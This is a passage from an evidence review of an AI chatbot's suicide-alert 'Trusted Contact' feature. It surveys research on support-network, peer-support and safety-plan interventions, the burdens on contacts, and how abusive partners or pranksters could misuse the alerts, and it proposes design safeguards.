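It was more informative about suicide attempts, which are more common than deaths. In the six trials that reported them, 5.3% of adolescents who had the treatment being tested attempted suicide, compared with 11.0% of the others. All six treatments combined individual therapy with some family work. Another meta-analysis, *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality*, found that individual treatment reduced suicide attempts by about 25%, but found no clear benefit from treatments that involved only the family. This suggests that Luis may help Dana most by getting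 her to a therapist and making sure she keeps going.

### The Village app

Village, an app from New Zealand, is closer than YST to what a technology company might offer. A young person who feels low or suicidal names one to five "buddies". The app then helps them write a message about how they feel, why, and what they would like the buddy to do. Buddies get tips on how to reply and short guides to depression, anxiety and self-harm.

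In *Acceptability and Feasibility of “Village,” a Digital Communication App for Young People*, Thabrew, Kumar and Steadman (2023) tried the app with 26 people aged 16 to 25, all of whom were already having therapy or taking medication. Twenty-one of them enrolled at least one buddy and completed the trial. Two-thirds of the 21 buddies who registered were friends, and only three were parents.

Over three months, the average depression score fell from 18.1 to 12.7 out of 27, a statistically significant improvement. The average score for suicidal thoughts also fell, from 77.7 to 57.3, but with so few people this drop could have been due to chance. The final average was still well above 41, the score at which a clinician should investigate further.

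The trial doesn't show that the buddies helped. It had no control group and all the participants were in treatment, so they might have improved anyway. A few of the people invited declined because they had no suitable buddy, and they might have struggled most.

The interviews are more useful. One user who had avoided any talk of mental health with a friend began to open up in person. Another said her father used to reply "like he was reading off a script" but had since learned to respond in his own way. But some users and buddies, especially those who already knew something about mental health, found the app's suggested wording robotic. ChatGPT could avoid this problem because it can write a draft that sounds like the user.

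One user complained that notifications arrived only while the app was open, so a buddy could easily miss a message from someone in trouble.

Village also searched messages for risky words. When it found one, it offered the person who had typed it a helpline or a call from the research team within 24 hours, but didn't alert the buddies. This happened three times. Two users had typed "burden" or "suicidal ideation", and one buddy had typed "useless" and "not good enough". All three told the researchers that they were fine. The 13 users interviewed reported no self-harm or hospital stays during the trial, which is reassuring, but they were only half of the group.

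Thabrew and colleagues justified the design partly by saying that YST had reduced suicide for over a decade, but the follow-up showed fewer deaths overall and no significant difference in suicides. A company could easily make the same mistake when advertising a feature like Trusted Contact.

### Safety plans that list people to contact

The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known kind of safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together. Brown, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, describe its six steps:

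1. Notice the warning signs of a crisis.
2. Try something distracting that you can do alone.
3. Go to people or places that take your mind off it.
4. Ask someone you trust for support.
5. Contact a professional or a crisis line.
6. Make it harder to reach anything you could use to kill yourself.

The plan gives friends two different jobs. At the third step, Dana could ask Priya to watch a film with her without mentioning suicide. At the fourth, she would tell Luis how bad things are. An alert can do only the job in the fourth step, because it tells Luis what is wrong. When the danger isn't immediate, ChatGPT could first suggest that Dana ask Priya to watch a film, which may be a much easier request for someone who can't bear to worry a friend.

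Safety plans have better evidence than any of the programmes above. In 2018 Stanley and colleagues compared 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for US veterans. Some departments made a safety plan with each patient and followed up with at least two phone calls, while others gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients with a plan and calls attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers hadn't assigned departments at random, so the patients may have differed in other ways. In 2021 Chani Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety plans and similar methods, with 3,536 participants. They found 43% less suicidal behaviour among people who had made a plan, but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts.

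But these studies tested the whole plan, and sometimes phone calls as well, so nobody can tell from them how much of the benefit came from listing friends. Locking away a gun or a stock of pills may have helped more. A clinician also helped write the plans, so those that Claude users write alone may work less well, particularly for someone who can't think of anyone to list in the fourth step.

Many people also forget the plan once they have written it. Brown and colleagues made a plan with 64 young people from sexual and gender minorities in Philadelphia who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous month. Half also got an editable copy in an app, with phone numbers they could tap to call, and six half-hour video sessions with a peer mentor. The mentor asked whether they had used the plan and what had made it hard to use. After two months, 39% of this group reported using their plan monthly,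 compared with 15% of those who had only the plan. Suicidal thoughts fell in both groups, and the trial was too small to show whether the mentors had a lasting effect on those thoughts.

An alert could help if Dana forgets in a crisis that Luis is on her list. This is a reason to combine alerts with safety plans, but it doesn't show that an alert works as well as a plan. When a user names a contact, ChatGPT could suggest making a safety plan and prompt the user to share it with that person. Luis would then know in advance what usually helps Dana.

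### Peer support

*Peer Intervention following Suicide-Related Emergency Department Presentation* argues that peer workers may be especially good at guiding people through the stigma that follows a suicide attempt and through a confusing health system. Luis may know nothing about that stigma or how to navigate the system.

The strongest test so far of whether peers prevent suicide attempts found no benefit. In *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan*, Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues (2025) recruited 455 adults from psychiatric wards, about nine in ten of whom had attempted suicide, and randomly assigned half to three months with a peer worker. The pairs usually met weekly at a place like a coffee shop, until the pandemic moved all meetings to phone and video. King, who led the YST trials, was one of the researchers.

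Participants read short autobiographies of the available peers and chose one, so they picked their helper but didn't already know them. The peers had been suicidal themselves, held a state certificate and had at least a year's experience. They took 24 hours of training for the trial and attended weekly supervision. They asked about suicidal thoughts at every meeting, and a clinician was on call if the answer was worrying.

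Six months later, 14.9% of people with a peer and 17.2% of those without one had attempted suicide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Pfeiffer and colleagues found no effect (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.09). Suicidal thoughts fell steeply in both groups, by about the same amount. The peers also made no significant difference to loneliness, hope or the feeling of being a burden, although the researchers had designed the programme to reduce that feeling and improve people's sense of belonging.

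The trial does not rule out a benefit from peer support. Only 62% of participants completed the six-month assessment. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in attempts from 36% to 22%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The comparison group also got a call or other contact within 72 hours of leaving hospital, which may have helped them. Of those assigned a peer, 42% met them fewer than six times, although people who met more often did no better on attempts or suicidal thoughts than the comparison group.

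In the peer trial, two people with a peer worker died by suicide and nobody in the comparison group did. Both deaths could easily have fallen on one side by chance, so they don't show that peer workers caused harm. For the same reason, the one suicide in the YST group against three in its comparison group doesn't prove that YST protected people.

Peer support does somewhat better on other outcomes. *The effectiveness of peer support for individuals with mental illness* pooled 28 trials with 4,152 people with various mental illnesses. Peer support improved symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with peer support did better than about 58% of people without it, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Personal recovery, which includes hope and a sense of control over one's life, improved by a similar 0.15 standard deviations. Peer support had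 no clear effect on everyday functioning. Many of the trials were of modest quality.

The evidence on whether peer support reduces hospital use is mixed. Sonia Johnson and colleagues (2018) studied 441 people leaving the care of mental health crisis teams in England. Some got a recovery workbook and up to ten sessions with a peer worker, and the others got only the workbook. Within a year, 29% of those offered the sessions had returned to acute care, compared with 38% of the others. But when Steve Gillard and colleagues (2022) gave peer support to people leaving psychiatric wards in England, 47% went back into hospital within a year, compared with 50% of those without it. The results may differ because the workbook sessions were more focused, or because the people in the second trial were more seriously ill.

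Researchers don't yet know how much training peers need. *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention*, a 2026 review of 59 articles, found that most gave little detail on how peers were trained or supervised. A British trial may help show whether meeting in person matters. According to *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial*, National Health Service peer workers will deliver the Michigan trial's programme by phone or video, in up to 12 sessions.

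### What doesn't carry over to an untrained friend

YST's lower death rate doesn't show that a single message to a relative would prevent deaths. The teenagers in YST had three or four helpers each, and professionals phoned those helpers. Most of the deaths the programme may have prevented were from drugs. The participants were also 13 to 17 and had just been in hospital, whereas Trusted Contact is for adults, many of whom have never seen a psychiatrist.

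The Michigan peer trial also doesn't show that Luis would be useless. It tested weekly meetings with a stranger after a hospital stay, while Luis might come on the night Dana is in danger. He could take away her pills, drive her to hospital or stay with her until morning. Help at such a moment plausibly saves lives, since suicidal crises often pass, but none of the trials measured whether it does.

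Trained adults in YST often failed to stay in touch despite weekly reminders, so an untrained friend with no reminders will probably do less once the first fright has worn off. OpenAI could copy a small part of the programme by writing to Luis again a few days after an alert, with advice on staying in touch and helping Dana find treatment. It could also let users name more than one contact, as YST did from the start. Even then, many teenagers ended up with only one adult they could count on, or none.

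| Intervention | Helper | Training and support | Outcome | Relevance to an AI alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YST, first trial (2006) | Chosen adults and sometimes one friend | 1.5–2 hours | No overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts | Choosing the helper didn't make the programme effective |
| YST, second trial (2009) and follow-up (King and colleagues) | Three or four chosen adults | About an hour, then weekly calls from a professional | No effect on attempts; 2 deaths against 13 over 11–14 years | Closest precedent, but far more support than one message |
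| Village (Thabrew and colleagues) | One to five chosen buddies | Tips in the app | Less depression, no clear change in suicidal thoughts; no control group | Shows that young people will use such an app, not that it protects them |
| Safety plan with a clinician | Friends and relatives the patient lists | Usually none for the friends | Less suicidal behaviour, from the whole plan | Supports planning ahead; the user makes the call |
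| Safety plan with an app and mentors (Brown and colleagues) | Trained peer mentors | 16 hours, then weekly consultation | More use of the plan; too small to judge suicide risk | People need reminders to use the contacts they list |
| Peer support after hospital (Pfeiffer and colleagues) | A chosen peer worker, previously a stranger | 24 hours, then weekly supervision | No significant effect on attempts or suicidal thoughts | Says little about a friend who arrives during a crisis |
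| Peer support for mental illness (28 pooled trials) | People with experience of mental illness | Varied | Small gains in symptoms and personal recovery | May help over months; not a test of crisis response |

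## What the role asks of the contact

The adults in the YST trials had a training session, and in the second trial a professional also phoned them every week. If OpenAI's alert about Dana reaches Luis at 11.40 on a Tuesday night, he has only a link to a help page.

### The first hour

Luis first has to work out how worried to be. In its sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact only that it "recently" detected a conversation, so Luis can't tell whether Dana wrote to ChatGPT half an hour ago or that morning. He will probably compare the alert with how she has seemed lately, and she was laughing at lunch on Sunday.

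That comparison can mislead him. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with relatives, friends and colleagues of 14 young adults in England and Wales who had died by suicide. Looking back, nearly all of those interviewed could name warning signs. But they had also seen what the paper calls "countersigns", such as joking with friends, making plans or saying "I'm OK, mum". Some had heard the person mention suicide. One friend found it unconvincing because the man said it with a smile, and a father attributed his daughter's threat to drink.

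Luis has a plainer warning than most of these families had, and a trained person has read the chat. He could still explain the warning away, especially because OpenAI adds that its systems may have misinterpreted the conversation. But he doesn't have to decide whether the alert is right before he rings Dana, because ringing her is the quickest way to find out.

Then she doesn't pick up, which at midnight could mean she is asleep, avoiding Luis or unconscious. OpenAI tells contacts to try other channels and other people, but it doesn't suggest how long to wait. An untrained person could easily get stuck here. Some of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed had delayed acting because they misjudged the urgency and weren't sure what to do. OpenAI could suggest a limit, such as getting someone to her door if she hasn't answered within half an hour. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but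 Luis wouldn't have to choose one himself.

If she does answer, he has to ask about suicide, which many people fail to do. Jorm, Reavley and colleagues (2026), in *Supportive actions towards people with mental health problems in the community*, surveyed 6,045 Australian adults in July 2025. They asked people who had recently helped someone they suspected was suicidal what they had done, and asked people who had been suicidal what their helper had done:

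| Action | Helpers who said they did it | Suicidal people who said their helper did it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about thoughts of suicide | 73.2% | 41.8% |
| Asked about a plan | 43.6% | 23.8% |
| Said how much suicide would hurt family and friends | 61.4% | 49.6% |
| Tried to make the person understand that suicide is wrong | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Made sure the person wasn't alone, if the risk was immediate | 91.1% | 65.4% |

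The two columns describe different pairs of people, so they needn't match, but helpers probably also remember being more direct than they were. Experts advise against the third and fourth actions, and OpenAI warns contacts not to say "Think about how much it would hurt me". Luis may well say something like it anyway, because he is frightened and it would hurt him.

Finally, Luis has to decide whether to call for help. If Dana doesn't want to talk, OpenAI advises him to respect that as long as he believes she can stay safe for now. Even clinicians find that hard to judge. He may also fear what will happen to her if he calls. One woman in the British interviews hadn't phoned the police about a friend because she knew he was terrified of being detained in hospital.

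OpenAI's guidance also doesn't mention pills, weapons or anything else Dana could use to kill herself, although making these harder to reach is a standard part of a safety plan. Taking her spare pills home with him may be the most useful thing Luis can do that night, and he may not think of it.

### Parents who received alerts from MMGuardian

The closest study of people in Luis's position is about parents who use MMGuardian, a paid app that monitors a child's texts, web browsing and social media and alerts parents to a possible risk of suicide. For *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025), Burke, Bettis and colleagues invited US subscribers who had just received an alert to complete an online survey for a $12 gift card.

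Of 938 eligible parents, 421 enrolled and 290 completed most of the survey. The researchers then excluded 73 who weren't concerned after reading the alert. MMGuardian deliberately makes its alerts very sensitive, so some are about slang or about somebody other than the child. The remaining 217 parents were mostly white women, and their children were 14 on average. More than half of the parents had had suicidal thoughts themselves, and 22% had attempted suicide.

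About 70% of the parents saw the alert within five minutes. On a scale from 0 to 4, the parents rated their nervousness at 2.05 on average, sadness at 1.69, guilt at 1.31 and anger at only 0.56. The thought they endorsed most strongly was "We'll get through this", at 2.92. "I am responsible" averaged 2.5, and "This is my fault" only 0.9. Burke and colleagues emphasise self-blame, but parents are responsible for a 14-year-old, so agreeing with "I am responsible" doesn't necessarily mean that they blamed themselves.

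Most of what they did next was sensible. They commonly told the child they loved them, tried to learn more and helped them cope. About three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Nearly half limited the time the child spent alone, and about a third took steps such as finding and locking up dangerous items at home. Nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other device, which a teenager could easily take as punishment. Few called 911 or went to an emergency department.

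Most parents (62%) thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child, and 35% thought it had made no difference. But about a quarter thought the child now trusted them less.

These are the parents' own accounts, most of them given within about two days, and nobody asked the children. The share who said they had asked about suicide is close to what the Australian helpers reported, so it may be similarly inflated. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether any child became safer. Most of the parents were used to these alerts, having received about 15 each on average. Only 50 were both getting their first alert and learning for the first time that their child might be at risk. These parents are most like a friend who suspected nothing, but Burke and colleagues don't report their reactions separately.

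An adult's friend can do less than these parents could. A parent can usually lock the medicine cabinet, stay in the next room and book a doctor's appointment. Luis needs Dana's agreement for almost all of this, and a friend might not have a key to her flat or know how to reach her family. The parents using MMGuardian could also review what had triggered the alert, but OpenAI doesn't show Luis the chat.

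A friend may have it easier in other ways. Dana chose her contact and saw a warning before the alert went out, so she has less reason to feel spied on than a teenager whose parents installed an app. Because OpenAI's reviewers check each case, her contact is unlikely to receive 15 alerts.

### Weeks of watching

An alert is only a request for Luis to check in. But once he knows that Dana has thought about suicide, he may find it hard to stop checking. *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 interview and survey studies of carers. In 13 of the studies, carers described constant vigilance, which one carer called "red alert 24 hours a day". A Canadian mother crept into her daughter's room to see whether the blankets were moving, counted the pills, and sometimes took them all to work in her purse.

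Many carers also felt guilty, particularly parents, and many didn't know how to behave around the person. Some felt profound relief when they shared the responsibility with professionals, but professionals were often hard to find. *Help-Seeking in Suicidal Situations* is a Swiss interview study of partners, relatives and friends of suicidal adults. One participant phoned psychologists the day after a suicide attempt, and they all said they had a six-month waiting list. Following OpenAI's advice to help the user find professional support could therefore mean weeks of phone calls for Luis.

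Most of the people in these studies were caring for someone who had attempted suicide or been in hospital, and many were parents. A friend who gets an alert about a milder crisis will probably feel less strain. But the strain may be greatest for the people who make the best contacts. Maple, Wayland and colleagues (2021) surveyed 435 people for *Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors* and found a heavier burden among those who were closer to the person and had been in more frequent contact before the attempt. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they know well and have an ongoing relationship with. This is good advice for Dana, but the role is likely to hurt the person chosen.

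### When the person dies

Some contacts will do everything OpenAI asks, and the person will still die. The interviews by Owens and colleagues give some idea of what that may be like. One man kept his promise to his partner not to tell her mother how bad things were, and now wishes he hadn't: "I had an awful lot to lose and I ended up losing it anyway." A friend of another person had pulled away to protect himself because he sensed something terrible was coming. Several others had tried to talk to the person, but it hadn't been enough.

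Hindsight shapes accounts like these, and Owens and colleagues had no interviews about prevented suicides. We can't know whether telling the mother would have saved the woman or driven her away from the one person she confided in. But the interviews show that people can carry heavy regret even without a formal role.

An alert could make the regret worse. A brother who might otherwise have been able to say truthfully that he didn't know may instead have a message that arrived at 11.40 and that he opened at seven the next morning. Other bereaved people would much rather have been sent that message, even if they might have missed it. Nobody appears to have studied how contacts feel after an alert fails to prevent a death.

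### Training for friends and relatives

Courses for lay helpers reliably make people feel more knowledgeable and confident. It is much less clear that they help the person in trouble.

Mental Health First Aid, which began in Australia in 2000, teaches members of the public to recognise mental health problems, offer initial help and point people to services. Cochrane's *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health* (2023) reviewed 21 randomised trials with 22,604 participants. Only three, with 3,939 participants, could be used to compare people's mental health after six to 12 months in communities with and without the training. They showed no clear difference (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.28). The reviewers considered this evidence very uncertain and found no published data on harms.

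Pursuit's *Mental health first aid training works* objected that such talk could mislead people about the training's well-researched benefits. Both sides have a point, because they mostly discuss different outcomes. Another review, *Mental Health First Aid*, found substantial evidence of better knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but little evidence of how the help affects the people who receive it.

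QPR ("Question, Persuade, Refer") is a shorter course specifically about suicide. Trainees learn to ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* describes a 2008 trial in which training slightly increased staff members' knowledge and greatly increased their belief that they could help.

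Changing what people do seems harder. *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* describes a 2012 trial in which students who took QPR improved more in knowledge and skills than students still waiting for it. But both groups began to refer people and act on warning signs more often. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited QPR with a change that happened anyway.

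*The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* compared an Australian online course with online QPR, and confidence rose in both groups. Everyone had some training, so the trial can't show how either course compares with no training. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* found lasting gains in knowledge but only small increases in what trainees said they did. It left open whether the training reduces suicidal behaviour.

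Friends and relatives are also harder to train than professionals. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) studied a free one-hour Dutch course based on QPR. Only 1,142 of the 9,182 participants were relatives, friends or others taking it for personal reasons. Of these, 39.6% dropped out before the final assessment, compared with 14.6% of those taking it for work or study. If OpenAI required people to take an hour's course before becoming contacts, it would probably lose many who were willing.

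Confidence is useful because fear of saying the wrong thing silenced some of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed. But a confident contact can still respond badly, for example by telling a suicidal friend that suicide is wrong.

### "You're not responsible"

In its sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe". In its guidance for contacts, it says in one place that they are not "solely" responsible, which implies that they are partly responsible, and in another that the role doesn't make them responsible at all.

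These assurances may persuade people to accept the role, and they are fair, since nobody can guarantee another adult's safety. But the bereaved partner felt guilty because he loved her and could imagine having done something else, not because a company had given him a duty. A sentence in an alert probably can't do much to relieve that guilt, although some contacts may be glad to reread it later.

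The way Trusted Contact works also gives Luis reason to doubt the assurance. OpenAI tells him that he is part of "a broader support network", but he may be the only person in it who knows that anything is wrong. He would have better reason to believe that Dana's safety doesn't depend on him if OpenAI had a plan for when he doesn't respond. Until it has one, OpenAI could more honestly ask him to try to reach her now, tell him whom to call if he can't, and add that he can't control what she does.

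OpenAI also can't decide what the law requires of the contact. In England and most of the United States, people generally have no legal duty to rescue another adult. Exceptions include some close relationships, such as marriage, and people who have taken on someone's care. In 1977 an English court upheld the manslaughter convictions of a couple who had taken in the man's sister and failed to get help as she became helpless. Accepting an invitation from ChatGPT involves far less than that, and OpenAI's description of the role would support a contact who denied having taken on such a duty. But courts don't seem to have considered yet whether accepting creates one.

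Some other countries have a general duty to help. In France, a person can face up to five years in prison for deliberately failing to help someone in danger when they could have helped or called for help without risk. Germany has a similar offence with a maximum of one year. These laws apply to strangers as well as friends, so Luis would have the duty whether or not he had accepted the role. An alert that Dana "may" be in danger might not trigger it. If she told him on the phone that she had taken an overdose, that very likely would, and he could normally satisfy the duty by calling an ambulance.

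### Making the role easier

The most useful change would be to add a backup contact. Suppose each contact has a 50% chance of responding within half an hour. If OpenAI alerted Luis and Priya together, there would be a 75% chance that at least one responded in that time, but both would always learn about Dana's suicidal thoughts. If it alerted Priya only if Luis hadn't responded after half an hour, it would take an hour to reach the same 75%, but Priya would find out in only half of cases.

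Both calculations assume that Luis and Priya respond independently, which is too optimistic at three in the morning, when both are probably asleep. If OpenAI alerts them together, each may also assume that the other is on the way. OpenAI could tell each of them who else has the alert, but Dana might not want Luis to know that she confides in Priya. Alerting them in turn seems the better default, and OpenAI could alert both at once when the reviewer thinks the danger is immediate. Dana should choose the order in advance.

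A backup works much better if Luis can reply. The alert could have two buttons, "I'm contacting her" and "I can't help now". The second would alert Priya immediately instead of after half an hour, and Luis could press it if he were drunk, abroad or in no state to help. At present, a contact who is going through a bad few months can leave the role, which may take OpenAI up to a week to process, but OpenAI doesn't describe a way to pause it.

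The main drawback is that some people who could have helped will press "I can't help now" out of fear. OpenAI also shouldn't tell Dana that Luis pressed it, since she might take it as proof that she is a burden. If there is no backup, or Priya declines too, OpenAI will know that nobody is coming. Doing nothing would then be much harder to justify, which may be one reason for a company not to ask whether the contact can help.

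Some preparation would help with almost every step of that first hour. OpenAI already gives users sample sentences for a conversation with the contact, mostly about the role and the kind of support they would like. It could add a few practical questions:

- What is your current address, and who has a key?
- Who else may I call if I can't reach you?
- Is there anything at home that I should take away?
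- How long should I wait before I send someone?

This conversation would take ten minutes rather than an hour. But the answers would tell Luis much more about Dana than the invitation does, and she might abandon the sign-up if she had to discuss her pills first. OpenAI should therefore encourage the conversation without requiring it. Owens and colleagues suggest reassuring people that acting on a worry may save a life, even if it means intruding more than they normally would. Dana could give Luis permission to intrude herself, which would probably mean more to him than reading it on a help page.

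A follow-up message a few days after the alert could give Luis a helpline for himself and help him through the period when he is checking on Dana every few hours. But it would also put a second message about her suicidal thoughts on his phone, and OpenAI would have to keep a record of the alert long enough to send it. Worse, OpenAI may not know whether Dana survived, and a reminder to check in on her could reach Luis while he is arranging his sister's funeral. It would be safer to offer support in the original alert and let Luis ask for it when he wants it.

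## Coercion, false alerts and other abuse

Knowing who has a key to Dana's flat and which pills she keeps there would help Luis protect her, but it would also help someone who wanted to control her. OpenAI can't tell from a name and an email address which kind of person a contact is. People other than the contact can also misuse Trusted Contact.

| Who acts | What they need | What they gain | Whom it harms | Which defence applies |
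|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controlling partner who forces the user to enrol | Pressure, or a few minutes with her phone | News of her worst moments, and a reason to read her chats | The user | Private removal; a check by the reviewer before any alert |
| A contact who becomes abusive later | Nothing new, because he already has the role | The same | The user | A private yearly question about whether he is still the right person |
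| Someone with access to the user's account | Her password or unlocked phone | Her chats, and the chance to make himself the contact | The user | Asking for the password again before the contact changes |
| A prankster who provokes an alert | A few minutes at her unlocked computer | A frightened contact | The contact and the user | A way for the user to explain before the alert goes out |
| A fraudster who imitates an invitation | An email address or phone number | Passwords, money or personal details | The person who gets the message | A simple rule for telling real invitations from false ones |
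| An abusive user whose ex is his contact | Her earlier agreement to the role | A message from OpenAI asking her to reach out to him | The contact | An exit that takes effect at once |

The user can also be the abuser. A man can write about suicide to trigger an alert, and OpenAI may then ask his ex-girlfriend to check on him, even if she has blocked his number. She can stop being his chosen contact, but that may take a week. The reviewers can't ignore his threat, because it might be real.

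### Documented abuse and foreseeable abuse

Nobody appears to have reported a case of a partner misusing Trusted Contact. This is only weak reassurance, because the feature is seven months old and few victims would have a reason to tell a journalist. There is also little research on chatbots and abuse. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Nine of the 12 relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

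Abuse of similar technology is well documented. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out, compiled from earlier research. The means include spyware and hidden cameras, but also ordinary conveniences such as shared phone plans and cloud accounts. In recent surveys, more than 85% of US domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients who had experienced this kind of abuse. A partner who coerced the user into naming him as the contact, or who forced his way into the account, would be using similar tactics.

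Suicide threats are also a familiar tactic, and appear on the Power and Control Wheel, a chart of abusive behaviour that advocates in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up in the 1980s. People also report false emergencies. In 2017 a hoax caller sent police to a house in Wichita, Kansas, where an officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the dispute behind the call. The design of Trusted Contact makes both kinds of misuse foreseeable, but no one knows how often people will attempt them.

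### A partner named under pressure

Helen, another imaginary user, is married to Craig, who checks her phone and controls their money. He hears about Trusted Contact and tells her that a wife with nothing to hide would add him. She fills in the form while he watches, and he accepts the invitation. Trusted Contact allows only one contact, so Helen can't add her sister.

Three months later, Helen tells ChatGPT that she wants to die. She adds that Craig has taken her car keys and told her she will never see the children again if she leaves. The software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT warns her that it may notify Craig and suggests that she contact him herself.

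Her options are poor. If she removes Craig, OpenAI notifies him, and he will want to know why she did it at one in the morning. She also can't be sure removing him stops the alert. If she does nothing, she can only hope the reviewer notices what she wrote about him.

Suppose the reviewer sends the alert. It contains no quotations, but Craig learns from it that Helen has been discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and he demands her phone. *AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025), written for the Australian think tank Per Capita before Trusted Contact existed, pointed out that ChatGPT had no quick-exit button, which many domestic violence websites provide so that visitors can switch to a harmless page. It also noted that ChatGPT saves chats in a sidebar that anyone sharing the device can open. Craig can therefore read everything OpenAI left out of the alert, including that Helen has thought about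 leaving, and if she has deleted the chat, he knows she had something to hide.

Craig could also use the alert against Helen. In a survey of callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline published in 2014, about half said a partner had threatened to report them to the authorities as "crazy" to stop them getting something they needed, such as custody of their children. A message from OpenAI about Helen's state of mind would make that threat more believable. Making the alert vaguer would barely help, since Craig knows what the feature is for.

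### Comparing the defences

Private removal would help Helen most directly, because she knows that Craig is dangerous and software doesn't have to detect it. But if OpenAI only stopped sending the notice, Craig could still open her settings and see that he was gone. She needs an option that stops all alerts to him but leaves his name in place. Some users would do this to a kind contact like Luis, who would go on thinking that he might hear from OpenAI. That seems acceptable, because he isn't entitled to news about Dana and shouldn't treat the lack of an alert as good news. Craig could learn about the option from the help pages, so it must leave no trace that he could ask Helen to show him.

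A private yearly question works better for contacts who became abusive later, or whom the user has forgotten. *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009) tested a system in which friends help a user who is locked out of an email account. Of the 18 participants who obtained at least two of the three codes they needed, 13 had to ask whom they had named some months earlier. OpenAI should put the question inside ChatGPT rather than in an email, since a controlling partner may read the user's inbox. This won't protect Helen if Craig is sitting next to her when the question appears, because she will confirm him.

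The third defence is for the reviewer to check whether the user seems to be in danger from the contact. This takes little extra time, because the reviewer already has the conversation open, and it doesn't depend on Helen knowing about a hidden setting. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewers do this, or whether they can see the contact's name. They would need the name, and ideally the relationship, to know that the "Craig" or "my husband" in the conversation is the person about to get the alert. Even then, they would miss abuse that Helen described in a different chat, or that she doesn't think of as abuse.

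Reviewers would also suspect some innocent people, because someone in despair may write bitterly about a brother who only forgot her birthday. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 planned alerts would go to an abusive contact. If reviewers spotted 30 of these and wrongly suspected 5% of the other 950 contacts, they would hold back 30 alerts correctly and about 48 by mistake. These figures are invented, but they show why users need some other help when an alert is held back. The 48 users would lose a friend's help, and Helen would still be suicidal.

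The fourth defence is therefore to give the reviewer an alternative to alerting Craig. ChatGPT could ask Helen whether she would rather involve somebody else, and offer her the details of a domestic violence service as well as a suicide helpline. It should let her contact them herself, because Craig might answer if a service rang her phone. If the reviewer thinks she is about to attempt suicide, she may still need an ambulance, and its crew should know about Craig before they arrive.

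ChatGPT would have to handle cases of abuse more carefully than earlier chatbots did. Prakash and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, about technology-facilitated abuse. GPT-4o and Claude were prompted to put the survivor's safety first. Experts found 86% of the 268 answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. They rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe, so building a chatbot for survivors did not guarantee better advice.

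Many of the unsafe answers failed to warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate, an omission the experts noted on 80 occasions. Removing Craig is such a change, so ChatGPT should never suggest it to Helen without telling her that he will get a notice. The models in the study are old, and current ones may well do better. But the researchers tested single answers to fairly clear questions, and Helen's conversation is harder because she is both suicidal and in danger from someone else.

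*Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, warns advocates that chatbots lack emergency protocols for someone who reveals abuse or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has since built a process with trained reviewers for users who reveal suicidal thoughts. It doesn't describe an equivalent for abuse, although the same reviewers will read about abuse too.

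OpenAI should start with the reviewer's check and a way to secretly stop alerts. The yearly question is worth adding, but it would have come too late for Helen, whose crisis began three months after she enrolled.

### How brokerage firms bypass a suspected contact

US brokerage firms have faced a similar problem for years, because the person taking money from an elderly customer's account may be the relative the customer trusts most. FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for these firms, requires them to ask individual customers for a trusted contact. Under FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information*, the contact must be at least 18, and the customer can refuse to name anyone. The firm must explain in writing that it may tell the contact about the account, for example to address possible exploitation or ask about the customer's health.

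In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors had named someone, up from 38% in 2021, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Nearly half of those who hadn't were willing to if asked.

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm hold a payment or trade when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. The firm must tell the customer's trusted contact about the hold and the reason for it within two business days. It doesn't have to if the contact is unavailable, or if it reasonably believes that the contact has taken part, is taking part or will take part in the exploitation.

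FINRA says in its FAQ, updated in November 2026, that a firm can withhold the notice while it investigates a reasonable suspicion about the contact. If the investigation clears the contact, the firm should send the notice.

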